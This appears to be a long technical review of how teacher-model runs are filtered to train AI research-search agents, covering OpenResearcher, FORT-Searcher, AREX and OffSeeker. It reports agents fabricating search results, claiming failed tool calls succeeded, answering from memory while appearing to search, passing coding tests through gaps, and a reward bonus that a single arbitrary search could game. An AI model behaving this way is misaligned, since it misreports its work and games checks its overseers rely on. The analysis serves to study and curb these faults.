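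Reinforcement learning handles wrong reference answers better than ambiguous ones. If the reference is wrong, every run usually fails and the training discards the group. If two answers are valid but the reference lists only one, and sound searches find each half the time, the group looks like a useful mixture of successes and failures. GRPO then makes its largest possible update and penalises half of the runs for finding the other valid answer.

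Some projects remove bad questions in advance. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) drops questions for which it collected no correct run, and Zhang and colleagues drop those that o3 fails in every one of several attempts. These filters remove most questions with wrong reference answers, along with some that are merely very hard, but they miss many ambiguous ones. If a question has three equally easy-to-find answers and o3 always finds one of them, o3 will match the reference at least once in four attempts about 80% of the time.

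Gao and colleagues look for the ambiguity directly by having QwQ-32B answer each new question several times without tools, then checking whether any answer that differs from the reference is also valid. This can only find alternatives that the model already knows, but the questions most worth training on are those it can't answer from memory.

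## OpenResearcher: training on wrong answers worked as well

WebDancer and WebSailor both discarded every run that ended in a wrong answer, but neither project tested that rule by itself. OpenResearcher (Li et al., March 2026) did, by training one student on its teacher's correct runs, another on the wrong runs and a third on both. Each student correctly answered about 55% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus.

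### A closed library in place of the web

The roughly 6,000 questions are a random sample from MiroVerse, a public set of multi-step research questions. MiroVerse includes runs, but Li and colleagues judged them unsuitable, partly because the retrieved pages didn't always support the answer, so they had the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, generate new ones. To make sure the teacher could find the answers, they searched the live web once for each question, with the reference answer in the query, and kept about 10,000 pages, called the gold documents. They mixed these with 15 million pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and the teacher searched only this library.

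The student was Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA model with about 30 billion parameters. Fine-tuning took eight hours on eight GPUs, and no reinforcement learning followed. The released version was trained on the 55,000 correct runs and scored 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 20.8% for Nemotron-3-Nano without this training and 62.2% for the teacher. On the live web it scored 26.3% on BrowseComp, more than twice the 12.0% of WebSailor's largest model.

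### Three students, one score

In the central comparison, Li and colleagues kept the student, the training recipe and the test fixed and changed only the runs the student was trained on. The last two columns describe the full pools of runs they could choose from.

| Student trained on | BrowseComp-Plus score | Questions right, of 830 | Runs in the pool | Average tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
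| Correct runs only | 54.81% | 455 | 55,000 | 38 |
| Wrong runs only | 55.06% | 457 | 42,000 | 72 |
| Both | 54.46% | 452 | 97,000 | 53 |

The best and worst students are five questions apart out of 830. On a test that size, chance typically moves a score near 55% by about 1.7 points, so the test could miss a real gap of three or four points in either direction. The paper reports no repeat runs and doesn't state how many teacher runs each student was trained on. Li and colleagues decline to rank the three.

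The two training sets also differ in more than correctness. Questions the teacher almost always got wrong supply many of the wrong runs but almost none of the correct ones, so the student trained on wrong runs saw harder questions and longer searches. If it saw the whole pool, it learned from about three million tool calls, compared with two million for the other student. Practice on hard questions may have offset some of the harm from wrong answers, in which case correctness would matter more than the scores suggest.

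The result also comes from one teacher, one student and one test, which scores only the final answer. Nobody measured whether the student trained on wrong runs supports its answers as well as the others do. The student is prompted for an explanation with citations and a confidence score, so the material to check this exists.

### What a wrong run contains

The result is less strange given that the training loss puts no extra weight on the final answer, which is a few words at the end of a record containing dozens of searches. Li and colleagues argue that failed runs still teach the structure of a search, the order in which to use the tools, how to inspect evidence and when to stop.

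A student that perfectly imitated the teacher's wrong runs would fail every training question. But on new questions it would search as the teacher does, and the teacher answers 62% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. All three students scored seven or eight points below that, which may leave little room for a filter to improve the scores.

The student's starting point probably matters too. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a checkpoint with "Base" in its name, which normally means a model with no instruction training. Such a model has to learn to call a tool, read the result and call another. Correct and wrong runs teach this equally well, and learning it could account for most of the gain. A student that could already use the tools might be more sensitive to which runs it was trained on.

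In two runs by the released student, the final answer poorly reflected the quality of the work. In one, the student had to identify a singer from clues that included a song shortlisted for a US presidential campaign. On turn 12 it opened a news report about Hillary Clinton's song contest that listed a song by KT Tunstall, the correct answer, and on turn 13 it repeated her name in its reasoning. Then a search result mentioned the contest's winner, Céline Dion. The student spent 77 more turns trying to make Dion fit the other clues and named her with 92% confidence. An outcome filter would discard this run, including a dozen turns of good research.

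The other question asks for the month a murder trial began after a music group lost a parent. The student correctly answered June, and Li and colleagues present the run as a success. But its explanation says the victim was the mother of Tito Jackson of the Jackson 5. She was his former wife, and the group that lost a parent was 3T, the couple's three sons. The student found the right trial but misidentified the group, and an outcome filter would keep the run.

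### How often a right answer had a document behind it

Errors like that one don't mean that right answers are usually unfounded. On BrowseComp-Plus, where people have verified the gold documents, Li and colleagues recorded which runs found one in their search results and which opened one. They published the results as percentages, which fit whole-number counts over 830 runs, one per question. Assuming that every gold document a run opened had first appeared in its search results, the counts are:

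| What the run did | Runs | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a gold document | 527 | 457 (87%) |
| Found one in the search results but opened none | 246 | 21 (9%) |
| Never found one | 57 | 3 (5%) |

Of the 481 right runs, 95% had opened a gold document, compared with 20% of the 349 wrong ones. This is the study's best argument for the outcome filter, because keeping only right answers would raise the share of runs that had opened a gold document from 63% to 95% without anyone reading the steps. Runs that opened none were rarely right, and most of the 24 that were had seen a gold document listed with a short excerpt that may have held the fact.

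Opening one gold document doesn't necessarily give a run all the evidence, because a question can require several. Still, a correct answer on this test is good evidence that the search succeeded.

### Right answers with the documents missing

The training questions look different. Li and colleagues reran the teacher on them with four attempts per question, once with the normal library and once without the 10,000 gold documents. They then trained a student on the trajectories from the run without the gold documents.

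| Library | Gold-document hit rate | Teacher's runs that were right | Student's BrowseComp-Plus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gold documents | 29.54% | 56.86% | 54.81% |
| Without them | 1.73% | 43.81% | 6.35% |

Removing the documents that supposedly held the answers lowered the teacher's score by 13 points and the student's by 48. So the teacher often didn't need those documents, but without them its runs became nearly useless as training data.

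If the hit rate is the share of runs that reached a gold document, at least 96% of the correct runs in the reduced library never reached one. Even if every run with a hit was correct, 42.08 of the 43.81 points of accuracy came from runs without a hit. The same calculation gives at least 48% for the full library.

The paper doesn't define the hit rate, but a "hit" apparently means opening a gold document. When Li and colleagues took away the teacher's tools for opening pages and searching inside them, its hit rate on BrowseComp-Plus was 1.45%, but it still got 43.86% of the questions right. Gold documents must have appeared in its search results far more often than 1.45% of the time. This definition doesn't fit perfectly, since an agent that cannot open pages should have no hits at all. If it is right, many of the 48% could have read the answer in an excerpt, which was impossible for the 96%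 because a document removed from the library can't turn up in search results. The few remaining hits are probably pages that FineWeb also contains.

The teacher may have remembered its right answers. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which also trains search agents on a teacher's runs, reports that the strongest models often use their own knowledge to narrow the candidates to a handful in the first step, and then need to do little checking.

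The teacher may also have found the same facts on other pages, since FineWeb is large and many facts appear on more than one site. The gold labels are likely to be incomplete, because they come from a single web search per question and cover fewer than two pages on average. Any supporting page that search missed has no label, so it stays in the library when the labelled pages are removed.

A test on BrowseComp-Plus gives some evidence that the training questions concern much better-known facts than the benchmark's do, facts that a large model is more likely to remember and the web more likely to repeat. NVIDIA's *Deep Research Trajectories with NeMo Data Designer and MCP Tool Use*, a guide to building such pipelines, reproduces the figures from an earlier OpenResearcher appendix. GPT-OSS-120B scored 56.0% with the benchmark's own documents, 31.2% when FineWeb's 15 million pages surrounded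 the gold ones, and 0.71% with FineWeb alone. Memory and stray pages were therefore enough to answer 0.71% of the benchmark questions, compared with 43.81% of the training questions.

The student's collapse suggests that the teacher answered from memory. If the teacher had found its answers on unlabelled pages, its runs would show searches that led to a page with the answer, and a student should learn from them about as well as from the others. From runs where the searches fail and the teacher answers anyway, the smaller student learns a habit that doesn't help it on BrowseComp-Plus, where even the teacher can't answer from memory.

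However, two details of the comparison are unclear. Its 54.81% is identical to the score of the main model, which learned from runs drawn from 16 attempts per question, so Li and colleagues probably reused that score instead of training a new student on four. If 43.81% of runs are right, four attempts at each of 6,000 questions yield about 10,500 right runs, a fifth of the main model's data. They also don't state whether they filtered the missing-document runs by final answer. Neither a smaller dataset nor unfiltered runs seems enough to explain a score of 6.35%, since WebSailor's 2,000 runs were enough for a useful cold start and wrong runs did no visible harm in the main comparison. A fault in training could explain it, and repeating the experiment would help to rule that out.

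If Li and colleagues did apply the filter, this is the clearest known case of a correctness check accepting a whole data set of bad training examples. They could fairly easily tell whether the teacher got its answers from memory or from other pages by asking it the same questions without tools.

### Tests of the same question elsewhere

Research on mathematical reasoning has produced similar results. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model made 16 attempts at each of 3,000 problems, producing 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. Students trained only on the wrong solutions gained almost as much as those trained on the correct ones, and the same was true in science and coding. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) found a small benefit from filtering. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 53.5% after training on correct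 solutions, 50.3% on wrong ones and 50.0% on both.

In *Hint Tuning* (2026), filtering 1,000 solutions by their answers left 421 and removed mostly long attempts at hard problems. The standard deviation of solution length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. OpenResearcher's filter has the same bias against long attempts at hard problems.

For command-line agents, the results conflict. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student scored 12.4% after training on all runs and 5.06% after training on only the successful ones, but the unfiltered set was three times as large. *Terminal-World* (2026) partly addresses this difference in size, finding that removing failed runs hurt students more than a general cut in data did, possibly because the failures covered harder tasks. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) found no real difference on one set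 of tasks (56.4 with the filter, 56.0 without) and a gain from filtering on a harder set (55.4 with, 53.2 without). Scores vary by two or three points between trials, so the gain may be noise.

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) took 8,100 tasks that four teachers had all solved and trained a separate student on each teacher's runs. Although every run had passed, the 32-billion-parameter students scored from 15.5% to 20.6%. The best student was trained on runs from DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest of the four teachers at solving tasks, and the worst on runs from Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest. DeepSeek inspected files before changing them far more often. When Yang and colleagues stopped the student from learning those inspection steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%.

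They also trained students on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed runs. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 16.1%, slightly more than it did after training on Claude's 8,100 successes. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 3.5%, compared with 10.5% after training on DeepSeek's successes. The failed set was less than a third of the size, so less data may explain some of both drops, but the smaller student's score fell far more. OpenResearcher's student is close in size to the larger one, so its result may not carry over to small models.

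Two studies contradict OpenResearcher more directly. In *Dockerless* (2026), training a coding student on all 16,000 available runs did not improve its score on any of three tests. Training on the 4,000 runs that an automatic verifier ranked highest did improve it. This also gave higher scores on all three tests than training on 4,000 random runs (47.7 against 44.3 on one), so the gain came from the selection and not from using fewer runs. In *BrowserForge* (2026), whose agents click through websites, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 24.0% when trained on raw runs and 33.3% when trained on filtered and rewritten runs.

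The results probably differ because the papers mean different things by "unfiltered". BrowserForge's raw runs include unfinished ones, and the Dockerless runs come from agents that wrote code without a working environment to run it in. OpenResearcher had already dropped malformed and unfinished runs, so its wrong runs are complete searches that reached a wrong answer. But even among coding agents, *SERA* (2026) found that students did about equally well whether the check on their training runs was strict, loose or absent.

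No one seems to have repeated the correct-versus-wrong comparison for research agents. The nearest study is by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, who ignored correctness and scored 80,000 runs by how they searched:

Q = 0.2 × SSR + 0.8 × CIR

CIR is the share of search queries that investigate a specific candidate, and SSR is the number of changes of direction per query. On a small BrowseComp subset, a 32-billion-parameter student trained on the 10,000 runs with the highest Q matched or slightly beat one trained on all 80,000. It also kept more of its mathematical ability, scoring 43.3% on a competition test where the other student fell to 26.7%. No student was trained on 10,000 random runs, though, so the result may show only that 10,000 runs are enough.

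*T-Search* (2026) applies a similar idea to parts of runs. It divides the teacher's work into rounds of searching and keeps the rounds that add needed evidence. It argues that judging a run by its final result throws away productive rounds and biases the data towards questions the teacher already handles well, but it doesn't compare students trained on selected rounds with students trained on runs filtered by final result.

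Most projects still filter by the final answer, and some add finer checks. *Iris* (2026), for example, also judges individual turns. Li and colleagues trained their released model only on correct runs, even though training on wrong ones had worked as well. NVIDIA recommends the same filter and suggests run length as a simple substitute, because correct runs were shorter in its trial of 64 questions. A length filter would also remove many of the searches on hard questions, and those searches may be what made OpenResearcher's wrong runs useful.

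A cleaner test would take questions that the teacher answers correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, then train one student on the correct runs and another on an equal number of incorrect runs for the same questions. Roughly half of OpenResearcher's 6,000 questions qualify, and Li and colleagues have released the runs.

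## FORT-Searcher: right answers named before any evidence

OpenResearcher's teacher gave many right answers without the documents that were supposed to contain them, and nobody established whether it had remembered those answers or read them on other pages. Whether the answer first appears in a tool's output or in the model's own writing gives some evidence. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FORT-Searcher* on several public sets of training questions. They then wrote new questions on which recall and luck should help less, and trained students on a teacher's attempts to answer them.

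### Three measures of a successful run

All three measures apply only to runs that end in the right answer, which are the ones an outcome filter keeps.

- Solving cost is the number of retrieval calls. Several searches in one turn count separately.
- Answer hit time is the first round in which the reference answer, or a known variant of it, appears anywhere in the run. It can appear in a tool result or in the model's own text.
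- Answer before evidence is 1 if the model wrote the answer before any tool returned it, and 0 otherwise.

For a run τ with reference answer y\*, the last measure is

I(τ) = 1 if pos_model(y\*) < pos_tool(y\*), otherwise 0

pos_model is the place in the record where the model first writes the answer, and pos_tool is the place where a tool first returns it. If no tool returns the answer, pos_tool is infinite and the run scores 1.

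Among the four invented Hamar runs, the sound search scores 0 because Hamar appears on the local history page before the model names it. The run from memory scores 1, and so does the run with the invented quotation, because the model wrote that sentence itself. The lucky guess scores 1 only if Hamar appeared in none of the results from its three useless searches. A list of Norwegian railway museums that included Hamar would lower its score to 0, because the formula depends on whether the answer's name appears, not on whether the text supports it. The opposite error is also possible, since a run that proposes Hamar as a hypothesis and then finds a page proving it scores 1 even though its answer is grounded.

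Human annotators checked 100 runs that the formula had flagged and 100 that it had not. They confirmed a shortcut in 89 of the flagged runs and found shortcuts in 3 of the unflagged runs. If those error rates hold elsewhere, a measured rate of 20% is about right (0.20 × 0.89 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 20.2%), but when the measured rate is 2%, the true rate is closer to 5%.

String matching may also miss answers the model worded differently. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-5.5 judged by meaning whether the model had proposed the answer first. It found this in 16.0% of 200 successful runs on the new questions. String matching found it in 11.0% of a separate sample. Some of that gap could be chance, since the samples are small.

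### Long searches with early answers

OpenSeeker, a public set of training questions, shows why the number of calls alone is a poor measure of how much searching a question requires. On average, successful runs on it made 50.2 calls, but the answer had appeared by round 2.5. In 20.0% of them, the model named the answer before it appeared in any tool result. A round can contain several calls, so the answer may have taken more than two or three searches to appear, but most of the searching still came afterwards.

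The earlier version compared seven question sets, with the same agent attempting 200 questions from each:

| Question set | Model named the answer before any tool | Step at which the answer first appears | Retrieval calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeker | 31.9% | 9.3 | 84.7 |
| DeepResearch-9K | 27.2% | 3.4 | 47.8 |
| REDSearcher | 11.8% | 18.7 | 92.1 |
| FORT (the new questions) | 11.0% | 46.9 | 141.0 |
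| DeepDive | 7.4% | 15.5 | 47.7 |
| MiroVerse-Voyager | 5.7% | 5.9 | 30.6 |
| InfoSeek | 2.0% | 5.7 | 20.6 |

OpenSeeker's figures changed a great deal between the two versions, so only comparisons within one version are safe. The most useful one is between DeepDive and DeepResearch-9K. Their runs are equally long, but the model named the right answer before seeing any evidence nearly four times as often on DeepResearch-9K.

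MiroVerse-Voyager belongs to the collection from which OpenResearcher drew its questions. Its low rate of 5.7% is weak evidence that OpenResearcher's teacher did not mostly answer from memory, because a good search engine often returns the answer before the model has any reason to write it down. OpenResearcher had removed the pages most likely to give the answer that early.

A student could learn something useful from a trajectory that names the answer early, such as one where a careful agent finds the right name in its second search and spends the next forty checking it. But the student will see few examples of searches where the answer takes a long time to find.

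### Four ways around the search

Most projects make questions harder by adding clues or steps. Deng and colleagues give a formal reason why this often fails. They call a subset P of a question's clues *identifying* if only one candidate satisfies every clue in it. For an agent that has no relevant knowledge and never guesses, they prove that

average calls ≥ Q\* ≥ the smallest value of max{M(P), dep(P)} over all identifying subsets P

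Q\* is the fewest calls that can confirm some identifying subset of the clues. M(P) is the fewest calls that could return evidence for every clue in P. dep(P) is the number of searches an agent must make in sequence because each needs a name found by the previous one.

The minimum covers every subset of clues that identifies the answer, including subsets the question's writer did not intend. If some of the clues identify the answer, adding another cannot raise Q\*, because an agent can ignore it. If one search using words from the question returns a page that identifies the answer, Q\* is 1, however complex the rest of the question is. The agent may still take longer, because it has to find the shortest route first.

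Three kinds of shortcut lower this bound, and a fourth gets around it by breaking the assumption that the agent knows nothing:

- One page covers several clues. In the Hamar question, a single obituary might mention the laboratory fire, the seed exchange and the station. The FORT pipeline takes facts about the same subject from different sources, such as Wikidata, web pages and Google Maps. It also combines records, for example by noting that two artists played at the same venue when no single page is likely to say so.
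- One clue is enough. Only Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in two different scientific fields. The pipeline prefers a weaker fact, such as work at a French university, which narrows the field only in combination with others.
- The question contains searchable names. An agent can type "Harvard University" or "1863" straight into a search engine. The pipeline writes "an Ivy League university" and "the second half of the nineteenth century" instead. It can even turn the number 17,921 into a five-digit prime whose digits sum to 20.
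- The model already knows the answer. A teacher that recognises the botanist can name Hamar in its first thought. The pipeline therefore starts from obscure subjects, preferably ones without an English Wikipedia page.

A strong search agent then attempts each draft. If it succeeds in too few calls, the pipeline looks for the shortcut and rewrites the question. One draft asked for the director of a film released in the same year as an aviation incident. The clues that the Soviet Union had shot down the target and that the flight had left from a place with four runways were enough to identify one Cold War incident, and therefore the year. A clue about the digits of the film's running time then narrowed the options to a single film. The rewritten question refers only to "a certain country during the Cold War" and an international airport, and its clue about the running time is looser, so the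 agent also needs the clues about the plot and the composer.

If the agent fails on a draft question, the pipeline restores some detail in case the question is too vague. Blurring leaves some questions with several valid answers, as it did in WebSailor. In a manual audit, only 72% of the unsolved drafts had a unique answer before repair, compared with 90% after. Even among the drafts that needed no repair, 6% had another plausible answer.

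The rewriting delays the answer more than it discourages recall. Repairing drafts that had a shortcut raised the average number of calls from 33.9 to 82.7, but lowered the share of correct answers named before any evidence only from 17.0% to 12.0%. Deng and colleagues also removed one part of the pipeline at a time, testing 3,000 questions for each. Without the blurring of names and numbers, the answer appeared at round 9.3 instead of 16.1. Without the preference for obscure subjects, the model named the answer before any evidence in 15.3% of its successes, compared with 12.7% for the full pipeline.

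### Students trained by imitation alone

The students learned by imitating DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with no reinforcement learning afterward. On BrowseComp, a 35-billion-parameter student rose from 62.9% to 83.3%, compared with the teacher's 84.4%. Scores on that test vary by about one point by chance, so the student and teacher are hard to tell apart. A 9-billion-parameter student rose from 57.4% to 75.2%, and a 4-billion-parameter one from 53.2% to 74.4%.

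These scores depend partly on context management, which in the earlier version meant clearing the history and restarting when a run reached its turn limit. With context management turned off for both trained and untrained models, training added between 5.3 and 18.9 points, depending on the model's size.

Deng and colleagues trained on 40,000 successful runs, so they did filter by outcome. Their experiments vary the questions but not the filter, and therefore can't isolate its contribution. They describe no rule for dropping runs in which the teacher named the answer before finding any evidence. They send a draft question back for rewriting if it takes too few calls, but they don't use the number of calls to select runs for the final training set. They therefore guard against shortcuts through the questions, while the filter checks only the final answer.

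Better questions seem to produce better student models. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.9% on BrowseComp after training on runs from the full pipeline, 58.1% when the team left out three of the safeguards, and 54.9% when it left out six. But removing safeguards also makes runs shorter and exposes answers sooner, so the seven-point difference could come mostly from practice at longer searches rather than from having fewer answers named from memory. A direct test would keep the questions fixed, drop the flagged runs and retrain.

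### Why rules about length are weak defences

WebSailor's filter required more than five tool calls. The average successful run on OpenSeeker's questions had about ten times that many, so such a minimum would remove few of the runs in which the model named the answer before finding any evidence.

A much higher minimum doesn't solve the problem either. In the earlier version of their study, Deng and colleagues drew three training sets of 12,000 examples from public data, choosing runs of different lengths. They added a fourth set from their own questions and trained a student on each.

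| Training runs | Average calls | Step at which the answer first appears | Model named it before any tool | Student's BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, shortest | 40 | 9.4 | 10.5% | 47.1% |
| Public, middle | 85 | 16.0 | 15.6% | 48.4% |
| Public, longest | 140 | 22.3 | 18.1% | 49.5% |
| FORT | 140 | 47.0 | 11.4% | 52.9% |

Choosing longer public runs raised the share of answers named before any evidence from 10.5% to 18.1%. Some of the increase may come from the mix of question sets, because the sets with long runs include OpenSeeker, where the model names the answer first unusually often. Students trained on the longer runs still scored better, but only by 2.4 points for runs three and a half times as long. Students trained on the FORT runs, which were no longer than the longest public ones, scored another 3.4 points higher. Each score has a margin of error of a point or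 two, so this ordering is plausible but uncertain.

An agent can also meet a minimum number of calls by continuing to search after it has what it needs. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus and recorded when each search brought in new evidence. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenResearcher's teacher, made a median of 19 more searches after the last one that found new evidence, while GLM 5.1 made a median of one. These medians combine right and wrong runs, and the wrong runs had much longer tails. But a rule that counts calls would treat GPT-OSS-120B's extra searches as thoroughness.

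The opposite rule, which keeps the shortest correct run for each question, has a worse bias. It removes considerable waste from many successful runs, but it favors answering from memory, which is the quickest way to be right. Of the four Hamar runs, it would keep the one that named the town in its first line and made a single pointless search.

The bias grows with the number of attempts. The invented teacher from earlier answers from memory in a fifth of its runs, and 28% of its correct runs come from memory under an ordinary outcome filter. If it makes four independent attempts per question, the chance that at least one is a correct answer from memory is 1 − 0.81⁴, or 57%. Nearly every question has some correct run, so if answering from memory always takes fewer calls than searching, about 58% of the shortest correct runs come from memory. With 16 attempts, the figure is 97%.

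In *HyperEyes*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this rule to train an agent that searches with both images and text. Their teacher tried each question under a tight limit on turns and then under looser ones, and they kept the shortest correct run. Because a correct run might involve guessing from the model's own knowledge, they added two safeguards. Before sampling, they dropped every question that a 235-billion-parameter model could answer without tools. Afterwards, they removed runs whose reasoning lacked support or whose searches added no information. The whole process cut 271,000 questions to 30,000 runs.

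During reinforcement learning, the FORT-Searcher agent receives a bonus for reaching the right answer in few tool calls, as long as it makes at least one. Any search counts, so a model that can answer a question from memory can still get the bonus by running a single arbitrary search, unless the question filter has removed all such questions.

### How common unsupported right answers are

Several studies measured something close to a lucky guess or an answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent agents on search benchmarks with their tools removed. Liu and Zhu recorded which of their runs retrieved a gold document. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,350 runs by five agents into graphs that trace each part of an answer to a search result or to the model's own knowledge. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored coding agents' successful runs by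 how orderly they were and how closely they matched other successes on the same task.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Right runs in which the model named the answer before any tool did | 20.0% on OpenSeeker |
| *LiveBrowseComp* | BrowseComp questions that a model answered without tools in at least one of four tries | 20.4% to 44.5%, depending on the model |
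| Liu and Zhu | Runs that missed every gold document but were still right, on questions where some agents found one and others didn't | 2.2% |
| Sang and colleagues | Right runs with poor support, among 100 audited cases where the graph and the outcome disagreed | 32 |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Passing coding runs that reached a solution by a weak process | 10.7% |

The 44.5% and the 2.2% look contradictory, partly because the 44.5% counts a question as right if any of four tries is correct. The model's single-try score could be as low as 14%, if it is equally likely to get each question right, or as high as 44.5%, if it gets the same questions right every time. The four-try score is still relevant to training data, because trainers usually sample several attempts and keep every correct one.

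The larger part is that agents rarely fall back on memory once a search has failed. In one test, *LiveBrowseComp* let agents search BrowseComp-Plus with every document that supported the answer removed. Kimi K2.6 fell from 25.5% without tools to 2.3% with this search, and GLM 5.1 fell from 23.3% to 9.4%. Liu and Zhu's study also used both models. The remaining documents included misleading near-matches, which may have drawn the agents away from answers they would otherwise have given.

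This is fairly good news for the outcome filter. Runs that missed the evidence were right 2.2% of the time, but a trainer wants to know what share of the correct runs lacked it. On the same 366 questions, runs that retrieved a gold document were right 73.8% of the time. If hits and misses were equally common, about 3% of the right answers would come from runs without a gold document. With two misses for every hit, the figure would be about 6%. The calculation leaves out questions on which all six agents missed the document, and those are the hard ones where guesses make up most of the successes.

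The 2.2% figure supports filtering by final answer on obscure questions, but it doesn't apply to better-known facts like those in OpenResearcher's training set. On that set, the teacher was still right 43.8% of the time without the gold documents.

A low rate of missing evidence also doesn't mean that agents are discovering their answers. An agent can think of Hamar, search for "Hamar seed exchange station" and open the page that confirms it. Liu and Zhu would count that run as having found the evidence, Deng and colleagues would flag it for naming the answer first, and both would be right. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that their data cannot separate skilful searching from searching guided by what the model already knows.

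*LiveBrowseComp* suggests that this second kind is common. For every model tested, more than half of the search queries rested on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. When a search returned evidence for the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The second figure is more worrying because it means that agents often ignore what they find, whereas proposing a candidate and checking it is a sensible way to search.

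Sang and colleagues looked more closely at right answers with poor support. In their audit, most of the 32 such runs had searched too much, through near-duplicate queries. A smaller group, whose size they don't report, had succeeded by relying on the model's own knowledge. Each agent's accuracy implies that about 573 of their 1,350 runs were right, so even all 32 would be under 6% of the right answers. But the audit covered only the clearest disagreements between the graph and the outcome, so it would miss less obvious shortcuts. They also found that answers resting on unverified knowledge were more often wrong, so checking the final answer removes many of them.

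The coding result is the least comparable. Sahoo and colleagues examined 1,136 runs that passed their tests and classed 122 as lucky. In 42 of these, the agent kept trying similar fixes until one worked, which is wasteful but not unsupported. Another 15 were valid but unusual solutions. The nearest equivalents of a lucky guess are 41 partial fixes that passed because the tests had gaps and 19 short runs in which the agent never checked its work. Together they make up 5.3% of the passing runs. All these figures depend on where the team set the cutoff for a weak process.

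In the coding data, the rate of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, so the choice of teacher can matter a great deal. Ten of the 47 tasks accounted for 63% of the lucky passes. When lucky passes are concentrated in a few tasks, repairing or dropping those tasks, which is close to FORT's approach, may achieve more than inspecting every run.

The habit of confirming a remembered answer hurts a model when it doesn't know the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* tests this with 335 commissioned questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about the same effort on both. Recent, obscure facts may also appear on fewer pages, which would hurt an agent even if it searched well. A small student knows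 fewer facts than its teacher, so it more often faces questions it can't answer from memory.

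## AREX: removing runs with unsupported or invented evidence

FORT-Searcher guards against shortcuts by writing harder questions, and its filter checks only the final answer. *AREX* (2026), which describes two research agents from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, guards against them in the filter instead. The filter keeps a teacher's run for training only if someone could rebuild the answer from the evidence the run collected.

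### Four stages and no counts

The teachers search with the same tools that the students will use. Each run ends with an answer, the supporting evidence and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The team then removes runs in four stages:

1. **Real investigation.** A run must search over several rounds, keep track of what it has established and adapt to new evidence. The team removes runs that guess the answer directly, ignore results or never revise a wrong hypothesis.
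2. **Valid tool use.** Runs with invalid or unreliable tool calls, ignored results or unsupported references go.
3. **Grounded answer.** The answer must follow from the collected evidence. This stage removes runs that answer too early, make unsupported claims, contradict what they retrieved or rely on unjustified assumptions.
4. **Confidence.** Runs whose confidence score falls below a threshold go. The team doesn't publish the threshold.

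This list doesn't include a comparison with the reference answer, but the team mentions final-answer verification when it describes training, so it probably filtered by outcome too. The team doesn't say what judged the first three stages, though the judge was probably a language model.

*AREX* doesn't report how many runs each stage removed, and it doesn't compare its students with others trained without the filter. Its ablations test other parts of the training. The largest effect came from extra training on steps where a run found decisive evidence or dropped a wrong lead. Using random steps instead lowered the larger agent's BrowseComp score from 82.5% to 74.1%. Both sets of steps came from the same pool of runs, so this result doesn't test the filter.

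The 4-billion-parameter AREX agent scored 70.7% on BrowseComp, while FORT-Searcher's student of the same size scored 74.4% after training on runs that had passed only an answer check. Because the two projects also used different questions, teachers and ways of managing long records, this gap doesn't count against AREX's filter. FORT-Searcher's result does show that a small student can score well without such a filter.

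The confidence stage is probably better at removing wrong answers than unsupported right ones. On BrowseComp, 95.9% of the larger agent's right answers had a confidence of 90 or more, and 55.2% of its wrong answers had a confidence below 60. But if a teacher learned a fact in training, high confidence in it is reasonable whether or not the run found any evidence.

### Kinds of invention

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a more precise list of what a judge should look for. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on 33,000 runs that had passed five checks in a fixed order. The first four drop runs with empty or failed tool results, format errors, an unsuitable length or a wrong answer. In the fifth, a language model reads the whole run and rejects it if it finds any of six faults. The examples below are invented and use the Hamar question.

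| Fault | What the run does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call hallucination | Claims that a call succeeded when it returned nothing useful | "The archive page confirms the town", after the page came back blank |
| Keyword-result mismatch | Searches for one thing and gets another | A search for the botanist returns pages about a footballer |
| Fabricated search results | Reports information that no search returned | Quotes a sentence about Hamar from a page it never opened |
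| Process fabrication | Presents a plausible solution with false reasoning behind it | Argues that Hamar had Norway's only disused station |
| Cognitive inconsistency | Keeps a wrong belief despite contrary evidence, yet extracts the right answer | Settles on the wrong botanist, reads that he never kept seeds, and still answers Hamar |
| Logical error | Draws a conclusion that doesn't follow | "The exchange was by a lake, so it was in Hamar" |

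The fifth fault, clinging to a wrong belief, resembles the OpenResearcher run about the Jackson family, which found the right murder trial but misidentified the music group. This fault can also lead to a wrong answer. In one BrowseComp run, Sang and colleagues saw an agent link the clues to Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic without support, then keep collecting facts about them while other results contradicted the question. An outcome filter removes that run, but it keeps one in which the mistaken belief happens to lead to the right answer.

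The second fault isn't dishonest. Most long searches include a query that returns something irrelevant, so a judge that applied the rule literally would reject nearly all of them. It is unknown how strictly the judge applied it.

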